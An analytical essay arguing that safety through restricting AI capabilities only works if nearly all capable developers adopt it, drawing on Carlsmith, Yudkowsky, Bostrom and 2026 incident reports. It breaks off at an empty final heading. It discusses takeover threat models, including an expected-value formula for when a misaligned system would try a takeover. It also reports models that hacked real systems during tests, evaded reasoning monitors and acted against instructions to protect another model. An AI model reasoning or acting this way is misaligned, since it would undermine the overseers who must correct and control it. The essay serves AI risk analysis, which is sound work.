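# Why safety through restricting AI capabilities requires near-universal adoption among developers

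## The argument and the terms it uses

Developers of artificial intelligence can try to make an advanced system safe in two broad ways. They can shape its goals so that it does what they intend, which researchers call alignment. Or they can restrict the system by limiting what it can do, or who can use it, where and with what access. Restriction is appealing because developers don't have to get a system's goals exactly right if it is too weak, or too closely confined, to do much harm with the wrong ones.

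The standard objection is that a developer can restrict only its own systems. If another developer deploys an equally dangerous system without restrictions, the harm reaches everyone, including those who were careful. On this view, restriction protects the world only when nearly every developer able to build such systems adopts it.

"Every developer" here means every capable developer, which is any company, state or group that could build a system dangerous enough to matter, whether or not it chooses to. Most firms that work with AI could not build such a system, so their policies make no difference to the objection. A holdout is a capable developer that does not adopt the restrictions others have adopted.

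### Two kinds of restriction

Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which treats controlling a system's capabilities and controlling its circumstances as separate tools.

A capability restriction is a deliberate limit on what a system can do. The simplest form is specialization, as in a spam filter that can only sort mail. Carlsmith's more ambitious example is a system skilled at one kind of scientific research but not at hacking, persuasion, investing or military strategy. It might be about as useful for curing cancer as a more general system, and it seems much less dangerous.

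A developer can also leave out long-range planning. A navigation app works out a route to one address and has no plans for next month. What the developer leaves out, in the full version of this idea, is what Carlsmith calls agentic planning: making and carrying out plans, in pursuit of objectives, on the basis of a model of the world. (He also discusses giving a planning system only short-term objectives, but files that under what a system wants rather than what it can do. The two blur in practice, since a system on a tight schedule has less time to gather power and less reason to bother.)

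Developers can also restrict capabilities by capping training. For example, the small program that suggests the next word on a phone keyboard can't write a working computer virus, whatever the prompt. A cap can also apply after release if the developer freezes the numbers the system learned in training. Carlsmith thinks limits are easier to maintain in a frozen system than in one that keeps learning during use, because a system that keeps learning may pick up abilities nobody planned for.

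He argues that weakness helps in two ways. People can more easily predict and correct what a weak system does. And a weak system with bad objectives would struggle to gain or keep power, so it would do better to cooperate with humans and accept what they provide. But narrowness alone does not guarantee much safety, because a program that was good only at breaking into computers and copying itself could spread very far.

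A deployment restriction limits how a system is used without changing its abilities. One form is limited access. OpenAI, for example, first gave some users access to its language model GPT-3, then offered the model through an interface the company still controlled. Another form is limited options, as when a shop's chatbot can look up orders but has no means of issuing refunds. The third form, changed incentives, leaves the bad option open but makes it unrewarding. For example, a coding assistant could fake its test results, but if a second program reruns every test, faking gains it nothing.

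Human institutions rely on restrictions and incentives of this kind. Carlsmith's example is a contractor who cares about his own money and not his client's. The client pays him for the work and doesn't give him access to the company bank account, while the law and his reputation make theft not worth the risk. This arrangement works even if the contractor doesn't share the client's goals, but it depends on his being unable to hack into the account unnoticed. If he could, his incentives would be quite different. For the same reason, the security around an AI system has to improve as the system becomes more capable.

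The two kinds of restriction can differ enormously in the burden they impose. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, describes a regime that gathers all large clusters of AI chips into monitored data centers, tracks the production of new chips and restricts research that would undermine the arrangement. People could keep running existing systems freely, because those are not catastrophically dangerous. Once someone had trained a catastrophically dangerous system, governments would also have to monitor its use, even on small clusters, by either detecting forbidden tasks or verifying that chips run only approved models. The paper concludes that never training the dangerous model is far less burdensome than containing it afterwards.

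### What restriction can secure

The main danger in the argument is misaligned power-seeking. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes it in three steps: some capable systems develop goals that differ from human goals, they seek power to reach those goals, and humanity ends up permanently disempowered.

A system can have faulty objectives without seeking power. Carlsmith imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid. Its designers want it to supply two towns, but a flaw in its objectives makes it supply only one of them during certain storms. This system is misaligned and possibly very harmful, but it threatens only the town left without electricity. If it hacked into extra computers to plan its deliveries better, or resisted attempts to switch it off, it would be seeking power. The reason to expect such behavior from capable planners is that money,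 computing power and continued existence are useful for almost any objective. Carlsmith presents this as an empirical hypothesis rather than a logical truth, and he can describe systems that would be exceptions.

He worries only about systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power, make plans, and understand what gaining power over people would bring them. In 2021 he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from such systems by 2070 at about 5 percent, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 percent.

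The argument introduces restriction by distinguishing two standards of good behavior. Carlsmith calls a system *fully* aligned if no input compatible with the basic physical conditions of the universe would cause misbehavior that stems from its objectives. A system is *practically* aligned if none of the inputs it will in fact receive would cause such misbehavior. An input is information that arrives through the channels the designers intended, such as a typed prompt, so rewriting the system's internals does not count. A dog that would bite only strangers, but lives in a house that strangers never visit, is practically aligned but not fully aligned.

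The same distinction applies to power-seeking, where Carlsmith splits the designers' job in two. They must give the system objectives that cause no misaligned power-seeking on some set of inputs, and they must then keep its inputs inside that set. The larger the safe set, the less the second task matters, and with full alignment it becomes unnecessary. Deployment restriction is the second task. It limits the inputs the system receives without changing how the system would respond to others, so it cannot produce full alignment however well it works.

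Restricting capabilities reduces what a system can do with bad objectives but leaves the objectives unchanged. If the system can still plan and understand its situation, some possible input, such as a leaked password or material that teaches it a new skill, could make power worth seeking. For systems strong enough to be dangerous, restriction can therefore secure practical alignment at most. Very weak systems are an exception. Carlsmith judges a system by the abilities it actually has, not by what it would do if it were all-powerful, so a spam filter passes even the strict test. It passes because its abilities are so limited, and its good record is not evidence about how a stronger system would behave.

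Practical alignment holds only for a particular set of inputs, and the developer who maintains the restrictions controls that set. A second developer who builds a similar system, or runs a copy of the same one with wider access, exposes it to different inputs, and the first developer's precautions no longer apply.

### From one careful developer to many developers

Carlsmith thinks any safety strategy that relies on limited capabilities risks becoming obsolete once the field passes the level of ability at which it works. Developers have strong incentives to keep making the most advanced systems more capable. He allows that they might use less capable, well-behaved systems to discover safety methods that work at higher levels, but warns that those systems might not produce an adequate plan either.

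His discussion of the number of relevant actors is where the claim about adoption gets its footing. Once some actors can build the systems in question, more and more actors around the world will probably become able to, unless somebody makes an active effort to prevent it. Without a good deal of coordination these actors will differ in their beliefs, values and incentives. Some will be overconfident that their systems are safe. Others will tolerate more risk, or care more about profit and power than about costs that fall on other people, and some will work in places where no regulator or court pushes them toward caution. So even if many actors are careful enough, some plausibly won't be, and the larger the number of actors, the larger the chance of a failure somewhere. (Later sections take up a sharper version of this under the name of the unilateralist's curse.)

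Carlsmith says the number of actors matters only if safety takes some substantive care, a condition that people who repeat the argument tend to omit. If alignment turned out to be easy, it would be easy for every developer, and even a careless one would end up with a safe system.

He adds that the problem could get worse over time. Safety work takes effort away from improving capabilities, so developers who skimp on it may advance faster. Their rivals might then cut corners to keep up. If they don't, the least cautious developers could end up with the most powerful systems. However, he notes that responsible developers also tend to have more money and talent, which gives them an advantage.

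Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made the case more bluntly in an essay he first published in 2022. MIRI's revised edition, *AGI Ruin*, lists numbered reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broad abilities at or above the human level, will kill everyone. The fifth is that developers cannot build a very weak system and "declare victory", because other actors will later be able to build a stronger one and one of them will. Yudkowsky compares a system that is merely safe to a sponge, which does nothing dangerous but also does not stop a rival laboratory from destroying the world six months later.

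Yudkowsky argues that even if all the powerful developers agreed to hold back, this would only delay the danger, because chips are everywhere and knowledge of the methods keeps spreading. He estimates, without giving a derivation, that two years after the leading developer becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. In his view, only a complete worldwide halt to progress in both hardware and software would remove this time limit. That requirement goes further than near-universal adoption, because the agreement would have to cover each new developer that became capable, for as long as new ones kept appearing.

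The other reply is that a careful developer could use its own restricted system to stop developers who refuse to restrict theirs. Yudkowsky says no system is both weak enough to be safe and strong enough to do this. His example of the power required is a system that could destroy all the world's AI chips. He does not recommend destroying them, and chose the example as a slight overestimate of the power needed to prevent a rival project.

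Carlsmith's 2026 essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* separates restraint that one actor can undertake alone from restraint that several undertake together. Acting alone has the great advantage of not needing anyone else's consent. But a developer that uses its lead for safety work gets only the time that lead provides, and if it drops out of the race, the remaining developers still pose the risk it wanted to avoid. Carlsmith does not think this makes cooperation hopeless, and describes a simple game in which each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does.

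### The premises

Put together, the argument runs as follows.

1. A single unrestricted deployment of a sufficiently dangerous system can cause harm on a global scale.
2. Several developers can build such a system, or soon will be able to.
3. Those developers differ in how cautious they are.
4. Restriction is costly, because restricted systems are less useful and their makers may fall behind, so the less cautious developers have a reason to refuse it.
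5. Therefore, restriction by some capable developers leaves most of the risk in place.

The first four premises are empirical claims, and any of them could be false. Researchers can count the developers near the frontier, measure how quickly others catch up, and compare what companies do about safety and what it costs them. But nobody can run the experiment that would settle the first premise, so the evidence for it has to be indirect.

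Yudkowsky and Carlsmith also rely on the first premise to different degrees. Yudkowsky needs its strongest form, since in his account one failure ends everything. Carlsmith allows for a slower route, in which many deployments each add a small risk and the misbehavior of many uncoordinated systems adds up to a catastrophe that no single system caused. On that route, one holdout still makes things worse but may not be enough to cause a catastrophe.

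The step to the conclusion relies on a further empirical claim, implied by the word "most". The first four premises show only that some risk remains as long as there is a holdout. How much remains depends on how many holdouts there are, how capable they are, and whether the developers who accepted restrictions would otherwise have been the most likely to cause the disaster.

Carlsmith himself warned against assuming too quickly that the model describes the world. Pharmaceutical companies, like companies in many industries, gain by being first, yet they have not raced each other to the bottom on safety. He suggests that market forces, regulation and legal liability may have made the minimum level of safety high enough. These mechanisms don't always succeed, and his counterexample is climate change, where emitters still do not bear the full social cost of their emissions. He considers it an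 open empirical question which of the two cases AI will resemble.

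## Whether one unrestricted deployment can cause a catastrophe

The argument starts from the premise that a single unrestricted deployment can do harm on a global scale. AI could cause a catastrophe in several ways, and a lone holdout matters more in some than in others. One holdout is enough if its system could overpower everyone, including the people who built it. If many systems fail separately and the damage adds up, a holdout is only one contributor. A system might also do exactly what its owners want and give them so much power that nobody can oppose them. Aligning the system would not remove that danger, because it would come from the owners' intentions.

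### How one system could take control

If a holdout deploys a strong planner with faulty objectives and wide internet access, much else still has to go wrong before the harm is global.

The system has to want power enough to act. *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* (Carlsmith, 2024) sets out what this requires. The system must be able to choose a plan and stick to it. It must also care about some outcome in the world, over a period long enough for a takeover to succeed and help bring that outcome about. A system told to fetch coffee within five minutes gains nothing from a takeover that takes a month. Finally, the system has to think of taking over as an option, which most people pursuing everyday goals never do.

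Taking over must then look better than the alternatives. Carlsmith compares the system's favorite takeover plan with its favorite plan that involves no takeover, which he calls the best benign alternative. In simplified form, let *p* be the system's own estimate of the chance that a takeover succeeds. Let *W* be the value it puts on success, after subtracting whatever it dislikes doing along the way, *F* the value of a failed attempt, and *B* the value of the benign alternative. Trying makes sense when

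*pW* + (1 − *p*)*F* > *B*

or, as long as success beats failure, when *p* > (*B* − *F*) / (*W* − *F*). Set failure at 0 and success at 100. A system that values the benign alternative at 90 should try only if it expects to succeed more than 90 percent of the time, but if it values that alternative at 5, a 6 percent chance will do.

Developers can influence every term. They can train a system to dislike deception, give it more of what it wants when it behaves well, or make an attempt more likely to fail and make failure worse for the system. Deployment restrictions mostly lower *p*, so a holdout that drops them makes an attempt more attractive to its system, even if that system has the same objectives as everyone else's.

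A system that seeks power may fail to get it. It needs computing power, money, and people or machines that will act for it, and Carlsmith's 2021 report describes obstacles to each. Banks, data centers and governments watch for theft and intrusion. Factories that make advanced chips cost billions of dollars, and nobody can build one unnoticed. Copying itself might help a system a great deal, but a system that needs a large cluster of chips can't hide by running on a few home computers. How much a system skilled at hacking can gain also depends on the defenses in place at the time, which should be better than those of 2021.

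People may notice what the system is doing and stop it, which Carlsmith calls correction. A laboratory that sees its system trying to open a cryptocurrency wallet can easily shut it down. Correction is much harder once a system has copied itself onto an unknown number of computers around the world. And if the holdout doesn't notice the problem, or notices and carries on, its rivals can't switch off its machines.

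Weak systems are easier to correct than strong ones and more likely to misbehave where somebody will catch them. Carlsmith therefore expects warning shots, meaning early and containable cases of misaligned power-seeking, but he doubts that these will be enough. A developer that penalizes a system for lying may teach it only to avoid lies that people can detect. Stronger systems are better at predicting what people will notice, so the warnings may stop whether or not anyone has fixed the underlying fault. Some developers may also see the warnings and go ahead anyway. Carlsmith compares this to climate change, where scientists first calculated the greenhouse effect in 1896 and began to form a consensus in the 1980s, yet emissions continue.

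Finally, the system has to become more powerful than everyone who opposes it. A system can be better than the best individual scientist or strategist and still lose to large groups of people who have good technology of their own. To improve itself, it may need computing power, data, and trial and error, some of which can go no faster than physical experiments allow. If training the system took a huge amount of computation, training a better one may take even more. A rapid rise in ability would remove much of this protection, for example if AI systems had taken over most AI research. A lead of a few months might then give as large an advantage as a lead of many years does now.

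Carlsmith put the chance that misaligned systems would go on to permanently disempower humanity at 40 percent, assuming they had already sought power in ways that caused more than a trillion dollars of damage. That estimate covers the combined effect of many systems, so the chance that one particular system would do it alone must be lower.

### Many failures, or one powerful owner

Many competing AI systems could cause a catastrophe even if none of them ruled the world or had a plan for the whole planet. Carlsmith points out that no one person or institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees have very little say in what happens to them. Humans could end up in a similar position. The worrying case is one where nearly all the most capable AI systems seek power in misaligned ways and also drive most scientific and economic growth.

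On this slower route, a developer could judge, perhaps correctly, that its own system poses an acceptable risk when considered alone. A holdout matters roughly in proportion to how much its systems do in the world, so restricting one that runs a small share of the world's AI removes a small share of the direct damage.

One unrestricted deployment could set off failures in other systems that had been cooperating, including some that careful developers had built. A misaligned system may behave well for a long time because the risk of getting caught outweighs what it could gain by misbehaving. If another misaligned system disrupts society badly enough, misbehaving may become worthwhile.

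The danger from a powerful owner does not require the AI to be misaligned. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough to permit complete world domination. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) uses a definition written for states, under which the advantage is the ability to get the outcomes a state prefers across all forms of power and to keep that position indefinitely. The paper examines the possibility that the United States gains this advantage first, through new weapons, cyberattacks or influence operations that other countries can't match.

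It is not at all clear that AI could provide a decisive advantage. A country with nuclear weapons can retaliate, so anyone seeking to dominate it must reduce the expected damage from retaliation below a disastrous level. Being better at science or persuasion does not obviously achieve this. The advantage must also last, and a lead that rivals expect to close within a few years is not decisive.

But the prospect of a decisive advantage could cause a disaster even if nobody can obtain one. A government that believed a rival was about to gain one might start a preventive war, or recklessly deploy its own systems to keep up. Patell and Guest note that private ownership of the system would not necessarily reassure rivals. After Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American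 state power. And a government with good intentions today may have different leaders or intentions by the time it is able to dominate others.

### The case that one is enough

The fullest popular statement of the pessimistic view is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI. They think it makes little difference who builds an artificial superintelligence (a system far better than humans at nearly everything), because present methods would give it goals that nobody chose and humans would lose any conflict with it.

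Yudkowsky and Soares's claim doesn't depend on a particular method of attack. A beginner playing a strong chess program can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. Critics often object that no specific route to takeover is convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that a much less intelligent opponent should expect to find the winning route unconvincing, or not to think of it.

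In his 2024 framework, Carlsmith reconstructs the classic argument of Bostrom and Yudkowsky, which assumes that some systems will be able to take over very easily, with near-certain success and by many different routes. If they are right, *p* is close to 1, so the result of a failed attempt hardly matters and the condition for trying reduces to *W* > *B*. The system then needs only a slight preference for the world in which it has taken over. This is why Bostrom could imagine a system that conquers the world to keep checking that it has made one paperclip.

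Having many routes also makes any inhibitions the developer trained less effective. A system that refuses to lie can look for a plan that misleads people without meeting its definition of a lie. Blocking one plan does little good when a nearly identical one is available, which safety researchers call the nearest unblocked neighbor problem.

Bostrom's second argument works even if no system is that dominant. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, or gray, meaning mixed. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons were not a black ball, partly because they need materials that are hard to get. If anyone could have made them at home out of common materials, he argues, several people would have used them, and no ordinary police force could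 have stopped them all.

He argues that if technology keeps developing, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make devastation extremely likely, unless it first leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states can't reliably prevent small groups from doing things nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary widely enough that some will do terrible things.

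Under the hypothesis, an AI system could cause a catastrophe without being able to take over the world. A holdout's system could be quite ordinary as a strategist and still make one highly destructive technique available to people who want to use it, or it could find and use such a technique itself as a means to some other end. If attacking with that technique is much easier than defending against it, a single unrestricted deployment is enough, no matter how many friendly systems there are. But Bostrom's hypothesis is about technology in general. It doesn't establish whether AI development will produce a black ball, or at what level of capability.

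### The case that it is not

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who is himself seriously worried about AI takeover, replied to Yudkowsky in *Where I Agree and Disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He thinks Yudkowsky's story of rapid doom from a single failure describes what would happen if an extraordinarily powerful system suddenly appeared, but he expects many developers to build a long series of intermediate systems first. By the time one system could defeat humanity with exotic technology, he argues, other systems will either have caused a disaster by more ordinary means or have greatly advanced human science. The new system would therefore arrive in a much-changed world and face much stronger opponents than the people of 2022.

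Carlsmith similarly argues in his 2021 report that whether an AI system's bid for power succeeds depends on the strength of the opposition as well as the system's own ability. He expects future defenders to have better tools for detecting and containing bad behavior, including narrow AI systems and other systems that people have managed to make behave well. A misaligned system may also face misaligned rivals that have no reason to support its bid.

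Institutions can also respond to serious incidents, and Carlsmith expects that their responses might include product recalls, new laws, or even global bans that would seem unthinkable beforehand. In support, he notes that high-profile accidents helped reduce nuclear power use in countries such as the United States, that nuclear weapons spread less than he would have predicted in 1950, and that scientists have held back from cloning humans.

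All of this lowers *p*, and once *p* is well below 1, the other terms in the calculation matter again. A 1 percent chance of losing its only paperclip would give Bostrom's system a strong reason not to attempt a takeover. A commenter on *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* went further, arguing that a system might do better by selling its labor and buying what it wants. War is wasteful, and everyone with something to lose, including other AI systems, has a motive to fight back. Another commenter doubted that a misaligned system would put much value on any benign alternative, and expected it to prefer plans that look harmless while gradually giving it an advantage. A takeover by persuasion and bribery would also avoid much of the waste and resistance that war brings.

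The outcome then depends heavily on the offense-defense balance, which is how hard it is to attack compared with defending. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) finds that in several kinds of conflict, increased investment by both sides helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

A toy calculation shows why software might follow this pattern. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each independently find any given flaw with the same probability *q*. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The attacker gets in if it finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which happens with probability 1 − (1 − *q*(1 − *q*))<sup>10</sup>. The attacker gets in about 61 percent of the time if both sides find 10 percent of flaws, and about 94 percent of the time if both find 50 percent. But when both find 99 percent, the attacker's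 chance falls to about 10 percent, because the defender has repaired almost every flaw.

So better AI on both sides could eventually make the world's computers more secure, after a bad period. The same may not be true of every kind of attack. A company can fix software and send out the fix within days, but protecting people against a new disease means developing a vaccine, producing it and persuading people to take it. Bostrom's black balls are technologies for which the later improvement in security never comes, or comes too late.

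Relying on other AI systems for defense is also risky because they might not defend. *AGI Ruin* argues that playing AI systems off against each other stops working once they can reason well enough about one another to cooperate. Christiano replies that developers don't have to rely on the systems' incentives, since they can train systems to compete and select the ones that do it well. Researchers at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, have collected a little evidence for the pessimistic view, in case studies where a model acted against its instructions, sometimes to protect another model. These are test scenarios, and the behavior is far from a general alliance among AI systems. Still, Carlsmith says he is more optimistic about avoiding one all-powerful system than about avoiding a group of systems that could take over by coordinating.

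### Whether restricted systems could still defend

The optimistic reply assumes that other developers have strong systems of their own. If those developers have restricted them, the assumption may be false.

Suppose nine of ten capable developers stop at a level where even a system with bad objectives could not do much damage, while the tenth continues. When the tenth developer's system misbehaves, the other nine systems are poorly equipped to counter it, because the limits that made them safe also left them too weak to overpower anyone. Christiano's picture of steady progress across the whole field no longer applies, because most of the field has stopped.

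The claim that one holdout is enough to cause a catastrophe may therefore become more accurate as adoption spreads, which is awkward for advocates of restriction. A rogue system has many equally capable rivals if no developer restricts capabilities, but it may have none if its developer is the only holdout. This is not an argument for abandoning restrictions, since any of those rivals might be misaligned too. A later section covers how the total risk changes with adoption.

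In the toy calculation, if the attacker finds 99 percent of flaws but the defender's restricted system finds only half of them, the attacker gets in 99.9 percent of the time, compared with about 10 percent when the two sides were equal. Real defenders don't depend only on finding flaws, because they can also isolate important machines or watch for intruders. But the calculation still shows that a defender may lose the benefit of the later, safer stage if only the attacker reaches it.

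How well the nine developers can defend against an attack depends heavily on which kind of restriction they chose. A deployment restriction leaves the system's abilities intact. A developer can keep a very strong model off the open internet and have it search widely used software for flaws, which human engineers then check and repair. That would strengthen defenses before an attack. It would be less useful during a fast attack, when defenders don't have time to wait for human approval.

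Capability restrictions are harder to reconcile with defense. Carlsmith mentions specialized systems and systems with only short-term goals as possible defenders, and a narrow system trained only to recognize intrusions might be both safe and useful. But finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it. A developer that leaves hacking out of its system for safety also leaves out much of what a digital defender needs. The same is probably true in biology, where designing a defense requires understanding the threat.

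Carlsmith has a more general worry about the "alignment tax", safety researchers' term for the resources or performance that a developer gives up for the sake of safety. A reckless attacker doesn't give these up. Carlsmith warns that without strong coordination, this puts cautious defenders at a disadvantage exactly when they are using their own AI systems to contain somebody else's.

The defenders have advantages that the ten-developer example leaves out. Together they would probably own far more chips than the holdout, so they could run more copies of their systems for longer. They would also have the police and the courts on their side, and physical control of most of the world's power stations and factories. And they would only have to make a takeover fail, which is easier than preventing rival projects from existing, the task Yudkowsky thought no safe system could do.

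It is hard to know in advance whether a large number of weaker systems can make up for their lower ability. Ten thousand copies of a weaker system might find the same flaws as one stronger system, only more slowly, or they might all miss the same flaw. Restricted systems seem likely to cope with a holdout slightly ahead of them, but much less likely to cope with one several generations ahead. How far ahead a holdout can get depends on how long the other developers keep capabilities restricted and how quickly the holdout can advance on its own.

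### What the incidents and reviews of 2026 add

In 2023 Hadshar found no public examples of misaligned power-seeking in AI systems. There is now more evidence to consider. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that several of its models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during security tests, and OpenAI had also disclosed incidents, as Axios reported in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

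Anthropic (2026) later assessed four such incidents. In each, the company gave a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access. A configuration error had left internet access on, and the models attacked computers belonging to real organizations. The models were running without the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models for this kind of work, so the company had accidentally made small unrestricted deployments.

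Anthropic found that the models were reckless and reasoned in biased ways, but did not try to take anything over. It found no goals beyond the assigned exercise, no cooperation between copies and no attempt to hide what had happened. The model in the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, kept reasoning that it was in a simulation despite clear signs that it was not. When researchers replayed the episode with stronger hints that the harm was real, the model mostly continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a recreation of the test, it took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. Two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, although Anthropic is unsure how well the recreation predicts real-world behavior.

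These cases bear on some steps of the path to catastrophe more than others. They show that a system can do harm outside its test environment by pursuing a narrow task too hard, without seeking power. They also show that correction can be slow, since the earliest incident took place in January and Anthropic found it in August. The company's new live monitors catch such behavior reliably in tests. However, other monitors, which review a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the situation as unreal. That failure is a problem for plans that rely on AI systems to guard against other AI systems.

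None of the incidents came near the later steps, in which a system secures lasting resources and resists removal. The *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined these steps more directly. METR studied whether the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a set of agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the models plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against efforts to find and stop it. It expected the robustness of such deployments to increase substantially within months.

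In its August 2026 report, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophe from misalignment as low. Its previous rating was very low, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists. In October, three METR researchers agreed with the low rating as their best guess, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Their review was fairly light and based only on the internal version of the report.

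On this view, the leading models of mid-2026 were safe mostly because they could not yet cause a catastrophe. That is some evidence against the claim that one unrestricted deployment of a *present* system could cause one. It also supports capability restriction as a method. But a developer that rejects restrictions and builds a stronger system gives up the protection of limited capability, and METR's researchers had little confidence in the remaining protections.

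Nobody knows how far away the dangerous level is. When METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks in June, the tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from automated research had been low for the models of mid-July, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The same day, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that the company was developing its systems twice as fast as a year earlier. Faster development leaves less time to learn from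 each incident, though it doesn't prove that an explosive rise in ability is coming.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow. The company considers it very unlikely that its current models have severe, pervasive and undetected misalignment. If they did, it thinks its other precautions would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm, and a holdout might not have taken those precautions.

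## How many developers can build frontier systems

In December 2026, about ten developers could plausibly build a frontier system, meaning one at or near the highest existing level of capability. Three of them are clearly ahead. That is a small number for an agreement to cover. But a developer below the frontier can still be a dangerous holdout if it reaches a dangerous level of capability, and more developers pass any fixed level every year.

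### Who is near the front

The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single capability score. In November, *The Epoch Brief* reported a record score of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, ahead of 169 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The October issue gave Google's Gemini 4 Argon 166 (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). The eight-point gap between first and third place is about the same as the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out roughly eight months apart.

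These companies also use a great deal of computing power, or compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five American developers were using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a common Nvidia chip. OpenAI had about 1.7 million, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta 1 million and SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, 0.6 million. The estimates are rough, and DeepMind's true figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. A developer with 1 million could simultaneously carry out dozens of training runs the size of the one for GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model in 2023.

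Even fewer companies own the chips. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's count. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use and rent the rest. A newcomer with enough money could in principle rent compute too, since Epoch AI finds that a lot of it still goes to users other than the top developers. But anyone who wanted to keep newcomers out would need only a few owners to cooperate.

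Another way to count developers is to pick an amount of training computation and list everyone who has exceeded it. Regulators like this method because computation is easier to measure than capability. The European Union's AI Act sets extra requirements for models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). A list that Epoch AI compiled around mid-2025 has 33 such models from twelve developers: Anthropic, Aramco, ByteDance, Google, Huawei, Inflection, Meta, Mistral, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI (now SpaceXAI) and Z.ai.

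Twelve is close to ten, but the agreement is partly coincidence. Aramco and Inflection barely passed the threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, with about half the computation that OpenAI used for GPT-4. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot aren't counted, because they trained strong models with less computation than the threshold. In Epoch AI's score data, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 used a little over half the threshold amount and still scored far above GPT-4.

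Judging by recent results, about ten developers can build frontier systems. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google come first, followed by Meta and SpaceXAI, and then Amazon, Moonshot, Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek, which have all released strong models within the past year or so. The last few names are a matter of judgment, and this count would miss a secret government project.

### How far behind the others are

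Much of the evidence about followers comes from open-weight models. A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Once a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can withdraw it. Several of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights, so the lag of open-weight models behind the frontier is largely the lag of Chinese models too.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days major open-weight models lag behind closed ones. For each open-weight model, it counts back from the release date to the first day a publicly available closed model had scored at least as well on a common index. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on December 1. Earlier flagships fall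 in the same range, including Meta's Llama 3.1 405B at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

The lag is shortest when measured on release day. By December 3, no open-weight model had passed Kimi K3.1 Pro, so its lag had grown to 93 days. Raschka also notes that the closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

Most other estimates are a little longer. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. In July, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a gap of 4 to 7 months in hacking skills, down from 6 to 10 months in its earlier tests. Barry's estimate, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, is at the top of AISI's July range.

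Public tests may make followers look better than they are, because a developer can train toward questions it has seen. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models lagged by 4 to 6 months on the public ones but 8 to 10 months on the private ones. CAISI, the American government's testing center, also judged Z.ai's GLM-5.2 well below the strongest closed American models at hacking, although it was probably the best open-weight model at the time. Followers are therefore a few months behind on headline scores, but may be closer to a year behind on harder or less familiar work.

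Yudkowsky guesses that five other actors would be able to destroy the world two years after the leading developer could. If today's lags persisted up to that level of capability, five others might get there within a year. The lags may well not persist, though, because they arose while leaders kept releasing products that followers could learn from.

### How the ability spreads

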